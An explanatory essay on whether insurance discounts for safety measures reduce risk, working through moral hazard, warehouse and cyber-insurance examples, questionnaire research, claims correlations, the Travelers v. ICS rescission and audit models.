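# Do Insurance Discounts for Safety Measures Reduce Risk or Reward Checklists?

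## What a safety discount is and how to tell whether it worked

A safety discount is a reduction in the price of insurance that depends on a safety measure, a safety score or a good claims record. Car insurers offer one to drivers who let a device record their driving. Cyber insurers offer one to firms that report security controls, and employers with few injury claims can pay less for workers' compensation, the insurance that covers employees hurt at work. A safer customer costs the insurer less, so the insurer can share the saving and give the customer a reason to be safe. It is hard to establish whether such discounts have made anyone safer.

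The short answer is that some have. Drivers who accepted monitoring from a large US insurer had fewer accidents while the device was in the car, as Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, showed. But a discount that rests on the customer's word, or on a count of claims, can cut an insurer's costs without preventing a single accident, and a plain comparison of claims will not reveal which has happened. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, treats it as undisputed that insurance sometimes reduces harm. What remains open, in his view, is how often it does so, how strongly and under what conditions. (Trout works for a company that insures AI systems, so he has a stake in the answer.)

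### One warehouse, one policy

If a furniture warehouse has a 5% chance of a serious fire in any year, and such a fire does $2 million of damage on average, its expected loss is $100,000 a year, the probability of a loss multiplied by its average size. An insurer that covers the whole loss might charge a yearly price, or premium, of $120,000, which leaves $20,000 on average for staff, offices and profit. Before quoting a premium, the insurer does underwriting, which means deciding whether to cover the warehouse, at what price and on what terms. Underwriters cannot see a customer's true expected loss, so they estimate it from traits associated with risk. In US car insurance, according to Jin and Vasserman, the price is roughly a base rate multiplied by factors for the driver, the vehicle, the location, the past record and the amount of cover, plus an amount for overheads and markup. A safety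 discount can be another factor in such a formula, with a value below one.

Now a contractor offers to inspect the wiring and sprinklers every month for $20,000 a year, which would cut the chance of fire to 4% and expected damage by $20,000. The owner would also avoid an uninsured loss, say $10,000 a year from customers who would have left after a fire. Without insurance, the owner would hire the contractor, because the total benefit of $30,000 exceeds the $20,000 fee. With full cover at a flat premium of $120,000, the insurer gets the savings on damage, so the owner would be spending $20,000 to gain $10,000 and turns the contractor down. This is moral hazard, which means taking less care because an insurer will bear the loss, and it can happen even when nobody is reckless.

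The textbook remedy is to leave part of the loss with the customer. *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard* (Parra and Winter, 2023) traces this idea to the economist Kenneth Arrow. But the warehouse owner would have to bear $1 million of the loss from every fire for the inspections to break even, and the owner bought insurance to avoid a bill that large. Another remedy is to write the precaution into the contract. Parra and Winter note that a policy can specify the number of fire extinguishers or how often someone inspects the equipment, but a car policy cannot specify how attentive the driver must be.

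A discount encourages precautions that a contract can name, while leaving the customer free to decline them. If the insurer takes $15,000 off the premium for monthly inspections, the owner's total benefit is $25,000, which exceeds the $20,000 cost, so the owner hires the contractor. The insurer saves $20,000 in expected damage, gives up $15,000 and keeps $5,000. *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* applies the same logic to computer security, but its argument depends heavily on the insurer being able to observe a firm's security level perfectly. If the insurer can do this and ties the premium to that level, firms with insurance spend more on protecting themselves.

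### What the insurer looks at

Discounts differ in how much evidence the insurer sees before granting them. For a declared measure, the insurer has only the customer's word. The warehouse owner ticks a box or signs an attestation that the inspections take place, and the premium falls. Much of cyber insurance relies on this kind of self-reporting. Panda, Woods and colleagues (2019) put the discounts at up to 25% of the premium in *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts*.

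To audit a safety measure, somebody visits the warehouse, reads the contractor's invoices and tests a sprinkler. A visit will expose a contractor who does not exist, but it shows the building on only one day of the year, usually a day the owner knew about. When a discount is based on observed behaviour, the insurer avoids this problem by recording conduct as it happens, with heat sensors in the warehouse or a device in a car that registers speed and harsh braking. The insurer then sees months of conduct instead of an afternoon, but only what the sensor can detect while it is running.

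An insurer can base a discount on past claims without judging any precaution. An owner with no claims in five years pays less, whatever the reason, so the discount also rewards care that nobody thought to list. Parra and Winter explain that future prices can motivate care today, because a customer who avoids an accident looks like a better risk to every insurer who later sees the record. But luck makes a clean record weak evidence of care. Inspections that cut the warehouse's yearly fire risk from 5% to 4% raise its chance of five years without a fire only from 77% to 82%. Jin and Vasserman found the same problem among drivers, whose claims are so rare that they reveal little about risk in the short run.

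### Three ways to get 20% fewer claims

Suppose the insurer covers 2,000 warehouses and half of them take the discount. A year later, the discounted half has filed 40 claims and the other half 50. The discounted half filed 20% fewer claims, but the inspections may not be the reason. The figures below, all invented, show three histories that would produce the same claims data.

| What happened | Fires in the discounted half, year before | Fires in the discounted half, year after | Claims from the discounted half | Claims from the other half |
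|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting effect | 40 | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| Prevention effect | 50 | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| Reporting effect | 50 | 50 | 40 | 50 |

In the sorting case, the owners who took the discount had modern buildings and were already paying for inspections. The discount attracted safer customers but prevented no fires. This is the reverse of adverse selection, in which people with above-average risk tend to seek more cover. In the prevention case, the discount led owners to hire the contractor, which prevented ten fires a year. In the reporting case, there were as many fires as before, but ten owners who had small fires paid for the repairs themselves and didn't report them, to avoid losing their lower premium.

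An insurer that follows the same warehouses from before the discount to after it can detect sorting, because a building that was always safe shows no change. It also needs to follow warehouses without the discount, in case a wet summer cut fires everywhere. To detect unreported fires, it needs a count that does not depend on claims, such as fire-brigade call-outs or repair bills. In the best test, the insurer offers the discount to a random half of its customers and uses that count to compare fires between everyone who got the offer, including those who turned it down, and everyone who did not. Any difference in fires comes from prevention. If the difference in claims is larger, the excess comes from a difference in reporting.

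A trial of a workplace wellness programme at the University of Illinois shows how badly the naive comparison can mislead. The programme was not an insurance discount, but the problem of inference is the same. Researchers randomly assigned employees to have access to the programme or not. According to figures in The Incidental Economist, a health research blog, 10.8% of those with access left their jobs, against 12% of those without, which the blog interprets as no effect. Yet among those with access, only 7.2% of participants left, against 15.4% of non-participants, which makes the programme look like an excellent way to keep staff. Jones, Molitor and Reif (2018), in *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, found no significant effect on medical spending, health behaviour or productivity in the first year. The results after more than two years, on NBER's *Illinois Workplace Wellness* page,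 were much the same, apart from a lasting rise in health screening. Jones and colleagues point out that an employer could still save money on such a programme if it attracts or keeps people with low medical costs. An insurer can profit from the same kind of sorting, which is one reason why a profitable discount is poor evidence of a safer public.

A real discount can both change people's behaviour and attract people who were already safer. In the US monitoring programme, changed driving accounted for 64% of the gap in risk between monitored and unmonitored drivers, and Jin and Vasserman attribute the rest to safer drivers signing up.

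Changes in reporting are the hardest effect to see because an insurer's files normally record claims, not unclaimed losses. *Better Safe than Sorry?* (Abbring, Chiappori and Zavadil, 2008) examines a Dutch car insurer whose records also show claims that drivers withdrew. The insurer placed drivers in twenty price classes and moved them up after each clean year and down after each at-fault claim. A driver in class 8 would pay 45% of the base premium after a clean year and 80% after one claim. Drivers could withdraw a claim within six months and keep their class, even though the accident had happened. They did so for 2,463 of 34,491 at-fault claims, about 7%. Withdrawals were most common in the middle price classes, where a first claim raised the premium most. Drivers probably absorbed more losses than this, because the count excludes accidents for which they never filed a claim.

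Abbring and colleagues also found that drivers with more to lose from a claim filed fewer of them, and concluded that at least part of this was a change in claiming. They could not tell from their data how much was safer driving. In *Moral Hazard and Dynamic Insurance Data*, Abbring and Chiappori used changes over time within French contracts to separate behaviour from selection and found no evidence of moral hazard, so a past-claims discount does not reliably change even the number of claims. Dutch drivers who withdrew a claim were giving up their own money, but in workers' compensation the discount goes to the employer rather than the injured employee. This makes claim suppression possible, which is employer conduct that keeps an injury from being claimed or correctly reported.

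### When the paper version pays

There is also the customer who collects the discount and skips the measure. Paper compliance means meeting the wording of a requirement without the protection behind it. At the warehouse it might cost $2,000 a year: a clerk fills in the inspection log at a desk. Whether that is tempting depends on six quantities. Let *D* be the discount, *R* the cost of the real measure, *B* its private benefit to the customer, *C* the cost of the paper version, *q* the chance that the insurer detects it, and *K* the penalty, meaning everything the customer loses if caught. Compared with doing nothing and paying the full premium, the customer gets:

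- from the real measure, *D* + *B* − *R*
- from the paper version, *D* − *C* − *qK*

The term *qK* is the expected penalty. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, uses the same first approximation for crime, treating a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine as equivalent to a $100 fine. This approximation is rough because it assumes that customers know the odds and are indifferent to risk, but it is good enough to show what matters.

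The real measure is worth doing at all when *D* + *B* is greater than *R*. It beats the paper version when *D* + *B* − *R* is greater than *D* − *C* − *qK*. The discount is on both sides and cancels, which leaves

*qK* > *R* − *B* − *C*.

For the warehouse, *D* is $15,000, *R* is $20,000, *B* is $10,000 and *C* is $2,000. The inspections are worth having, since $25,000 exceeds $20,000. The owner will prefer them to the clerk only if *qK* exceeds $8,000. If the only penalty is losing the $15,000 discount, the insurer has to catch more than about 53% of fakes. With a penalty of $60,000, catching about 13% is enough.

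The cancelling of *D* matters more than it may seem to. Say the penalty is $60,000 and the insurer catches one fake in ten. The real measure is then worth $5,000 to the owner and the paper version $7,000. Raise the discount by $10,000 and they are worth $15,000 and $17,000. With a fixed penalty, a more generous discount attracts both kinds of customer equally. (If the penalty is the loss of the discount itself, a bigger discount does raise the stakes. At $25,000 the required detection rate drops from 53% to 32%.)

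Customers also differ in *B*, and a completely unchecked discount changes the behavior of only a narrow range of them. With *q* at zero, an owner prefers real inspections to the clerk only if *B* is above $18,000, and an owner with *B* above $20,000 would pay for inspections with no discount. The $15,000 offer therefore adds real inspections only among owners whose private benefit lies between those two figures, a band as wide as the cost of faking. Owners above the band would inspect anyway, so the discount only sorts them, and owners below it submit fake paperwork. An expected penalty of $8,000 would lower the bottom of the band to $10,000, but raising the discount further would not widen it.

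*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) formalizes the inequality for scoring rules when people can either improve or fake what the rule measures. In the paper's example, an applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6, or misreport assets at a cost of 0.2 and lose another 2 if caught. When the institution detects 5% of fakes, misreporting has an expected cost of 0.3, so the applicant lies. At 40%, the expected cost rises to 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential instead. The two options have equal expected costs when the detection rate is 20%.

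Since deterrence depends only on the product *qK*, an insurer could use fewer inspectors and threaten a larger penalty. The simulations in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) support this, since the best policy audits the more valuable reports less often as the penalty grows. But if the insurer wrongly accuses a share *f* of honest customers, their payoff falls by *fK*, and the condition becomes (*q* − *f*)*K* > *R* − *B* − *C*. With a $60,000 penalty and a 5% error rate, the honest warehouse owner loses $3,000 of a $5,000 gain. At 10%, the expected penalty is $6,000, so the honest owner is better off refusing the discount. In a related result, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that a firm that does not bear the harm of false accusations will prefer severe penalties and little detection, while a planner who counts that harm will prefer the reverse.

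## Cyber insurance questionnaires

Cyber insurance pays for losses from hacked or failed computer systems, such as the cost of restoring data, notifying customers and defending lawsuits. Suppose a college with $200 million in assets wants $5 million of cover. Its staff fill in a questionnaire, often with help from a broker, a go-between with insurers. A senior officer normally signs it to attest that the answers are true. An underwriter reads the answers, perhaps telephones the IT staff, and works out a premium.

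US states make many insurers file their policies, questionnaires and pricing formulas, and anyone can read the filings. For *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies*, Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues (2019) collected 235 of these filings from New York, Pennsylvania and California, dating from 2007 to 2017.

### What applicants have to answer

The filings contained 34 different questionnaires, with a median of 26 questions and a maximum of almost 70. Insurers focused heavily on what data the applicant held, such as card numbers or medical records, and how much of it. Nearly all of them also asked about technical defences like firewalls, antivirus software and encryption. Most asked whether the applicant had written privacy and security policies, but seldom asked what was in them. Only one questionnaire included a question about how much the applicant spent on security.

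Insurers can fill some of the gaps in a questionnaire by phoning the applicant. *The Economics of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods, 2019) surveyed nine insurance firms about how they assess applicants. Eight regularly used forms, seven regularly interviewed the applicant's IT team by phone, and one regularly sent somebody to inspect the site. Several underwriters valued the calls as a way to judge an applicant's "security culture", but another complained that the person on the line often didn't know the answers.

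### How the answers enter the price

Romanosky and colleagues found 69 distinct rate schedules, the documents that set out how an insurer calculates a premium. Nineteen were essentially flat. In one of these, the insurer estimated a 0.20% yearly chance of a computer attack and an average loss of $49,800, for an expected loss of $99.60, and charged $153 to leave room for costs and profit. Eleven more started from a base rate and adjusted it for things like industry and claims history, but not for security. The remaining 39 took account of answers to security questions, so a better-defended firm had no formal way to earn a lower price under the other 30.

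Rate tables in a slide presentation by Romanosky and colleagues show roughly how much weight security answers carried in the schedules that used them. The tables may come from different insurers, so comparing them is only an illustration.

| What the table adjusts for | Lowest | Highest | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the firm's assets | $5,000 | $45,000 | 9.0 |
| Amount of cover, from $1 million to $25 million | 1.000 | 8.925 | 8.9 |
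| Industry | 0.85 | 1.20 | 1.4 |
| Two answers about a written security policy | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.5 |

The college's base rate, which depends on its assets, is $7,000. Cover of $5 million multiplies that by 2.987, and education, as one of the riskier industries, has a factor of 1.20, which brings the premium to about $25,100. The next factor depends on whether the college has an information security policy and whether somebody reviews it at least once a year and keeps it up to date. The underwriter picks a factor between 0.80 and 0.90 if both answers are yes, and between 1.10 and 1.20 if both are no. At the midpoints, the college pays $21,300 with two yeses and $28,900 with two noes, a difference of more than $7,500 a year. A college could get the lower premium by writing a policy and reviewing it every year, without changing anything about its computers.

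Security answers could affect the price more than the table suggests, because the insurer multiplies at least five such modifiers together. But Woods, who extracted the pricing rules from 26 US filings, found that security adjustments were usually a discount or surcharge of up to 25%, much of it at the underwriter's discretion. Some of the same insurers charged the largest firms 100 times what they charged the smallest. One insurer asked ten fairly objective security questions. Each moved the price by around 5%, and the full 25% discount required a satisfactory answer to all ten. On a premium of $25,000, which Romanosky and colleagues put at the top of the typical range, one more control would save about $1,250 a year. Woods doubts that such savings persuade many firms to invest, given what security controls cost.

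Price may not be the main way insurers influence security. Underwriters told Woods that many technical controls would not necessarily affect the premium but might determine whether the insurer offered cover. A college that needs insurance to satisfy its trustees would presumably care more about being refused cover than about $1,250.

The size of the factors has little to do with measured risk. In 56 of the filings, insurers explained to the regulator how they had set their prices. They drew on published surveys, competitors' rates, other lines of insurance and their own judgement. One had no cyber claims from the past three years. Another borrowed its loss trend from fiduciary liability insurance, which covers people who manage other people's money, such as pension trustees. In *The State of Cybersecurity and Opportunities for Cyber Insurance*, a 2022 presentation to an advisory council of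 the US Department of Labor, Romanosky said that insurers do not know which controls reduce risk best. He proposed matching application forms to claims to find out.

### What the forms left out

If insurers cannot rank controls from their own claims, they could still follow the security profession's advice. *Mapping the coverage of security controls in cyber insurance proposal forms* (Woods, Agrafiotis and colleagues, 2017) examined how closely they did so by matching each question on 24 application forms to two lists of good practice. The forms came from UK and US insurers and brokers and were dated 2008 to 2016. One list, ISO/IEC 27002, is an international standard that covers everything from staff vetting to encryption. The other, the Critical Security Controls from the Center for Internet Security (CIS), is shorter, more technical and ordered by priority.

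The forms covered the ISO standard reasonably well, though with gaps. Of the 24 forms, 23 asked about protection from malicious software, 22 about legal compliance, 19 about backups and 18 about encryption. They covered the CIS list less well. Its publisher describes the first five controls as essential, but no form had a question matching three of them: an inventory of devices, an inventory of software, and limits on administrator privileges (the power to change anything on a system). One form did mention administrator privileges, but for social media accounts. Only one form had a question matching a fourth control, secure configuration of computers. No form had a question matching the list's protections for email and web browsers.

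Even on common topics, the questions were incomplete. Fourteen forms covered weekly automatic backups, but only five covered whether the firm had tried restoring from one, and none covered keeping a backup that the main system cannot continuously reach. Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays, can also encrypt a connected backup, so a college could answer every backup question truthfully and still lose both its files and its backup.

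Woods and colleagues partly defend the insurers. They suggest that an underwriter might raise technical points by phone, and that it may be rational for insurers to focus on whatever limits the losses they pay for. They also note that longer forms put customers off. But they warn that checking only whether a control exists leads to "check-box compliance".

The forms have since improved, though it is hard to tell by how much. Adriko and Nurse (2024), in *Does Cyber Insurance Promote Cyber Security Best Practice?*, compared 68 forms from 2016 to 2023 with several standards, including Cyber Essentials, a UK government scheme with five basic controls. Firewalls appeared on 84% of the forms, secure configuration on 69% and user access control on 60%. But a form with a single question related to a control counted as fully covering it, which is a generous test. Even so, they found gaps in governance,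 incident response and recovery. The forms again averaged 26 security questions, though a few had fewer than five and one had 168.

### Matching answers to claims

*Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, a 2023 report by the insurance broker and consultancy Marsh McLennan, did what Romanosky had proposed by matching clients' answers to the firm's own security questionnaire with US claims data from November 2020 to November 2021. It counted both claims and notices of circumstances, which are reports to the insurer that did not lead to an insured loss. Overall, 9.6% of organisations had such an event during the year, compared with 18.8% in education. That gap is much wider than an industry factor of 1.20 would allow for.

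The analysts reduced each answer to yes or no and calculated a "signal strength" for each question:

signal strength = (share of "no" firms with an event) ÷ (share of "yes" firms with an event)

A value of 2 means that firms without the control had events twice as often as firms with it. A value of 1 means no difference.

| Control | Signal strength | Firms answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| Automated hardening (tools that enforce secure settings on every machine) | 5.58 | 96% |
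| Managing administrator rights on desktop computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| Advanced security software on laptops and servers | 2.23 | 82% |
| Target of patching high-severity flaws within 7 days | 2.19 | 24% |
| Fake phishing emails to train staff, at least yearly | 1.76 | 89% |
| Target of patching critical flaws within 7 days | 1.57 | 53% |

Of the controls studied, automated hardening had by far the strongest association with fewer cyber incidents. Marsh McLennan (2023) announced in its press release that organisations with it were "nearly six times less likely" to have an incident, and described the research as showing a "direct link" between controls and reduced risk. Hardening is a form of secure configuration, a topic that Woods and colleagues had found on one of 24 forms.

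Only 4% of firms answered no, so the figure depends on a small group. Marsh McLennan does not give the number of firms, but its percentages allow a rough estimate. In a group of 1,000 with the overall event rate of 9.6%, 40 firms would lack automated hardening and about 18 of those would have an event, compared with 78 of the 960 firms that have it. Even if hardening explained the whole difference, extending it to those 40 firms would prevent only about 15 of the 96 events. The same arithmetic for seven-day patching of high-severity flaws, which has a much lower signal strength, gives about 46 events prevented, because three-quarters of firms weren't aiming to patch that fast. A discount has the most potential to reduce risk where few firms already have the control, and signal strength doesn't measure how many do.

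Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, did surprisingly badly. Requiring it for remote access had a signal strength of 1.25, but requiring it for administrator accounts scored 0.85 and for the most critical data 0.84, which means firms that claimed either of those two protections had slightly more events than firms that didn't. The figure reached 1.44 only for firms that answered yes to all three questions. Marsh McLennan concluded that authentication helps when a firm applies it everywhere, because an attacker can use any entrance that lacks it.

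Marsh McLennan's follow-up, *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), fits that explanation. Each additional 25% of workstations and laptops with endpoint detection and response, software that watches a machine for signs of attack, was associated with a further 10% fall in the likelihood of a breach. Firms with phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication had a 9% lower likelihood than firms with weaker versions. (A criminal can use a fake login page to trick a user into revealing a texted code, but phishing-resistant methods are designed not to work on the wrong site.) Hardening again ranked first. The endpoint and authentication results suggest that a yes-or-no question misses much of what an underwriter needs to know.

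### Why these are correlations

Marsh McLennan's comparison has the same weakness as the one between warehouses, because firms with and without a control also differ in other ways. A firm that enforces secure settings on every machine probably also has competent staff, a chief executive who listens to them and a decent budget. Marsh McLennan examined each control on its own, and says the figures cannot be multiplied because firms tend to adopt controls together. Other controls and good management in general therefore account for some of the 5.58.

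Two results suggest that some security measures may partly be signs of a well-run firm. Patching critical flaws quickly has a lower signal strength than patching high-severity ones quickly, even though critical flaws are more dangerous. A plausible reason is that a firm that aims to fix even its less urgent flaws within a week is unusually well run. In 2025, Marsh McLennan also found that firms that rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious cyber event, even though a rehearsal mostly concerns what happens after the attacker is in. Marsh McLennan's explanation is that planning encourages better security habits and stronger controls, but firms with better habits may simply be more likely to hold rehearsals.

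The scores below 1 for multi-factor authentication probably arose because firms with valuable data, or firms that had already suffered an attack, adopted it sooner, rather than because it increases the risk of attack. If confounding can lower the score of a useful control to 0.85, it can also raise the score of a modestly useful one to 5.58.

Self-reporting distorts the figures in a different direction, making controls look weaker than they are. If a firm falsely claims to have a control and then suffers an attack, that attack is counted among the firms that reported having it. This may partly explain the weak results for multi-factor authentication, since a manager can answer yes in good faith while half the accounts are still unprotected. Patching has a similar problem because the question was about the firm's *target* for applying patches, so a firm that set a target of seven days but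 took sixty could still answer truthfully.

### Stronger evidence on particular controls

*Effectiveness of Security Controls* (Seymour and Woods, 2024) is the most useful overview of the research, written for US state insurance regulators. Both writers have an inside view of the industry. Seymour works for Coalition, a cyber insurer that sells monitoring along with its policies, so she has some interest in the answer. The summary nonetheless openly lists the limits of the evidence, including "no modern econometrics", meaning none of the statistical methods economists use to separate causes from correlations.

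Multi-factor authentication performs far better in studies of individual accounts than in Marsh McLennan's results for whole firms. Seymour and Woods cite a 2023 study by Meyer and colleagues in which accounts with leaked passwords were 98.56% less likely to be taken over if they had multi-factor authentication. In a 2019 study of Gmail accounts by Doerfler and colleagues, it stopped every automated attempt, although codes sent by text message stopped only 76% of targeted attacks. These findings are compatible with a signal strength of 1.44 for whole firms. If the college protects 95% of its 5,000 accounts, an attacker can still try the other 250, or any route that does not involve a login. Two firms that both report multi-factor authentication may also have installed quite different things. Seymour and Woods contrast this with vaccine research, where a doctor gives each patient the same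 substance with a reliable needle.

The firm-level evidence for prompt patching is stronger. Coalition found that customers with one unresolved critical vulnerability were 33% more likely to make a claim, and several other studies found that patching speed was among the best predictors of claims. Most of these studies used external scans of customers' systems, so their results don't depend on questionnaire answers. Investigations after claims also show attackers getting in through unpatched flaws, which provides a mechanism for the correlation. Seymour and Woods rate patch management as highly effective but accept that quick patching may also be a sign of good security generally.

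The largest differences concern devices at the edge of a network. According to Coalition, businesses with a particular model of Cisco firewall exposed to the internet were 4.7 times as likely to claim. Here too the mechanism is visible, since ransomware gangs scan the internet for such devices when someone announces a new flaw. But criminals might be targeting the product because it is popular, not because it is badly made. Insurers also affect the measurement. Once an insurer notices that a device predicts claims, it turns those customers away or makes them fix the problem, and the effect disappears from the next year's data.

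Fast patching and thorough multi-factor authentication probably prevent some attacks, but the evidence doesn't reliably show how many. The ranking of controls by signal strength is much less certain than Marsh McLennan's publicity suggested.

### From controls to discounts

A correlation is good enough for what Seymour and Woods call "passive" insurance, in which the insurer only selects and prices risks. They say an insurer needs to understand causation once it offers discounts to change what customers do.

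This is because the discount changes who answers yes. If a badly run college buys a configuration tool just to get 25% off, and nobody there maintains it, the insurer gives up a quarter of the premium and the expected loss hardly changes. Romanosky's presentation quotes Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

None of the studies described here compared firms that were offered a discount with similar firms that were not, so they do not show whether discounts led firms to adopt controls or whether attacks fell as a result. A randomised trial could show this, but it would have to be large. Woods calculated that detecting the effect of a security product that halves the attack rate would take more than 8,600 organisations, given that fewer than 0.3% of firms in most industries have an incident each year. At Marsh McLennan's rate of 9.6%, a standard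 calculation gives only about 900 firms for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Both figures are for a trial that randomises the control itself. If the insurer randomised the discount instead, and the offer persuaded one extra firm in five to adopt the control, the event rate among firms with the offer would fall only from 9.6% to about 8.6%. Detecting that in a single year would take around 28,000 firms.

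Testing whether a discount changes behaviour would be much cheaper. If offering one raised the share of firms that patch within a week from 24% to 44%, a trial with about 170 firms would probably detect the change, provided that someone checked the machines rather than relying on the form.

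## How cyber insurers check the answers

A cyber insurer can check a customer's answers before it issues a policy, during the policy, or after an attack. Checking only after an attack costs the least, because most customers never make a claim and so never have to be checked. A 2022 dispute in Illinois shows what can happen when an insurer checks after an attack.

### Travelers v. International Control Services

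In December 2020, attackers used an administrator's username and password to get into the systems of International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Decatur, Illinois. When ICS later applied to the insurer Travelers for cyber cover, it disclosed the attack and said it had improved its security since. In March 2022 its president signed an attestation that the company used multi-factor authentication for administrative access, which is the obvious defence against a stolen password. Travelers issued a policy that began on 4 April.

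Ransomware hit ICS in May. Travelers investigated and, according to its court filing of 6 July, discovered that the company "only used MFA to protect its firewall" (MFA is multi-factor authentication), and not to protect the server or anything else. Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022) describes the filing as possibly one of the first of its kind. Travelers said that it would never have issued the policy if it had known, and asked the court for rescission, which means cancelling a policy from its start because the application contained a material falsehood. Rescission would remove ICS's coverage for the May attack, which an ordinary cancellation in July would have left in place.

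On 26 August, before any trial, the two companies jointly asked the court to declare the policy void "from its inception". They agreed that Travelers would pay no one for past, present or future claims and that each side would bear its own legal costs, Insurance Journal reported. The court entered the order four days later. No judge or jury decided whether the answer was false or material, or whether the missing protection had let the attackers in. According to *Practical Implications of Travelers v. ICS for Cyber Insurance Brokers*, by Bortnick and Meer, the companies agreed only that Travelers "asserted" that it had relied on incorrect statements.

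So the case is weak as a legal precedent, but it is still evidence about how insurers check answers. Travelers required multi-factor authentication for the policy itself, so ICS had more at stake than a discount. Travelers also had a warning, because the 2020 attackers had used the kind of login that the attestation covered. By its own account, it learned of the problem only after the second attack. ICS did have multi-factor authentication in some places, and the settlement left open whether its officers lied or misunderstood what they were signing.

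### False answers and broken conditions

An answer can also be true when the customer signs it and become false later. An earlier dispute, between the insurer Columbia Casualty and the hospital network Cottage Health, involved both kinds of failure. A breach in 2013 exposed the medical records of thousands of patients, and Cottage paid $4.125 million to settle their lawsuit. Columbia then sued to avoid covering any of the settlement. Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers who represent policyholders, described the complaint.

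Columbia alleged that Cottage had given false answers in its application, including that it replaced factory default settings and regularly checked its systems for security patches. On that argument the whole policy was void. Columbia also relied on an exclusion for losses that resulted from a failure "to continuously implement" the controls described in the application. Under such a clause, a hospital that patches its systems in January, says so truthfully, and stops in March has told no lie, but it loses cover for a breach that results in June. The rest of its policy survives. (These were the insurer's allegations, not a court's findings.)

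An insurer that gives a year-long discount has good reason to want the second kind of clause, because a truthful application describes a hospital's controls on only one day. But few hospitals can keep every control working on every machine all year. Columbia also argued that a careless misstatement was enough to void the policy, even if Cottage had not meant to deceive anyone. The lawyers at Inside Privacy warn that such wording invites "post-loss underwriting", in which an insurer waits for a claim and then searches the application for mistakes, including innocent ones unrelated to the loss.

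### Why insurers wait

Insurers have a financial reason to wait until after a breach to audit. For their model of such audits, Panda and colleagues took prices from a Californian insurance filing. An information firm with $40 million in revenue would pay $3,630 a year for $1 million of cover, less a security discount of up to 25%, or about $908. They put the firm's chance of a breach at 1.5% a year and the median loss at $170,000. Quotes for a security audit ranged from $5,000 to $100,000, so even the lowest was more than the firm's annual premium.

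An insurer with 1,000 such customers would collect $3.63 million in premiums. Auditing them all in advance would cost at least $5 million, while auditing only the 15 or so that suffer a breach would cost as little as $75,000.

The model is a game between one customer and one insurer. The customer either has or has not invested in security before applying, and the insurer knows only what share of customers have. The customer decides whether to claim the discount, and the insurer grants it without checking. After a breach, the insurer decides whether to pay for an audit, which always reveals whether the customer had invested. If the audit shows that the customer claimed the discount falsely, the customer bears the whole $170,000 loss.

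After a breach, an audit is worth paying for only if the chance that the customer misreported, multiplied by $170,000, exceeds the cost of the audit. A 3% chance is enough to justify a $5,000 audit, but a $100,000 audit requires a 59% chance. If the insurer thinks false claims are rarer than the threshold for its audit, it never audits, and every customer claims the discount whether or not it has the security.

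One might expect everyone to be honest once audits are cheap enough. The model does not predict this. If every customer were honest, each audit would be a waste of money and the insurer would stop, at which point lying would pay again. What the model predicts is a mixture, in which the insurer audits some breaches and some unprotected customers lie. For a customer who is indifferent to risk, lying stops being profitable when

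audit rate > discount ÷ (chance of breach × loss).

With the full 25% discount, the insurer audits about 36% of breaches ($908 divided by $2,550). With a 5% discount, it audits 7%. An insurer that could commit in advance to a higher rate, and convince customers it would follow through, would get honest applications, but it would also be paying for audits that it expected to find nothing.

Panda and colleagues probably make auditing look less attractive than it is, because the insurer in their model doesn't treat a breach as evidence that the customer lied. In their simulation, a firewall prevents 80% of breaches. If 1,000 customers claim the firewall discount and 400 of them are lying, about six of the liars and two of the 600 honest firms will suffer a breach in a typical year. The chance that a customer lied therefore rises from 40% to about 77% after a breach, which makes even the $100,000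 audit worth its cost.

Insurers seem to have audited very little. In 2019, Panda and colleagues knew of one case in which an insurer had refused a cyber claim because the customer had not followed the agreed security practices. They inferred that most insurers never audited, though they acknowledged that some refusals could have ended in private settlements.

### A severe penalty that rarely arrives

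Losing $170,000 of cover sounds like a strong deterrent, but it can happen only to a firm that has a breach. If the insurer audits every breach and catches every liar, the expected penalty is still 1.5% of $170,000, or $2,550 a year. A liar has a 93% chance of getting through five years without a breach. The 1.5% rate comes from Romanosky's *Examining the costs and causes of cyber incidents* (2016), which put the yearly rate in most industries below 0.3%. At 0.3%, the expected penalty falls to $510. That is less than the $908 discount, so the firm would profit from a false claim even if the insurer audited every breach. (A median ignores the rare breach that costs millions, so the true figure is higher, although losing this policy cannot cost the firm more than its $1 million limit.)

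Honest answers also don't make a firm secure. The firewall in the simulation costs $2,960. At the 1.5% breach rate, with the insurer auditing every breach, an unprotected firm does best by admitting that it has no firewall and paying the full premium. Buying the firewall and taking the discount would leave it $2,052 worse off, and lying would leave it $1,642 worse off on average. The audits stop it lying, but it still has no reason to buy the firewall unless that would save it more than $2,052 a year in losses the policy doesn't cover. Panda and colleagues could not show the discount changing anyone's security, because their model fixes each customer's security before the game begins.

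Firms that made a mistake face the same penalty. Panda and colleagues count a customer as having misrepresented its security if it was "fraudulent or simply careless", and the insurer they describe refuses to pay in either case. A firm might have bought the firewall but have a one-in-five chance of having left part of its network outside it. If such a gap leaves the firm as exposed as one with no firewall, and the insurer audits every breach, the firm loses $510 a year in expected cover, more than half its discount. Another firm may have made the same mistake and never find out, because nobody attacked it.

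A firm can respond to this threat by checking its machines more carefully before it signs, which might well uncover a real gap. It can also spend the money on drafting its answers well, which protects it against its insurer but doesn't protect it from ransomware. Inside Privacy advises customers to involve risk managers, IT staff and, if necessary, outside security experts in completing the application, and to have lawyers examine the policy's wording before they buy it.

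Bortnick and Meer draw a different lesson from the ICS case, recommending that insurers ask for evidence before issuing a policy and again at renewal. They also recommend outside scans and penetration tests, in which a specialist tries to break in with the customer's permission. A penetration test can reach an unprotected server inside the network, but it takes skilled labour and costs far more than a scan.

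### Scanning from outside

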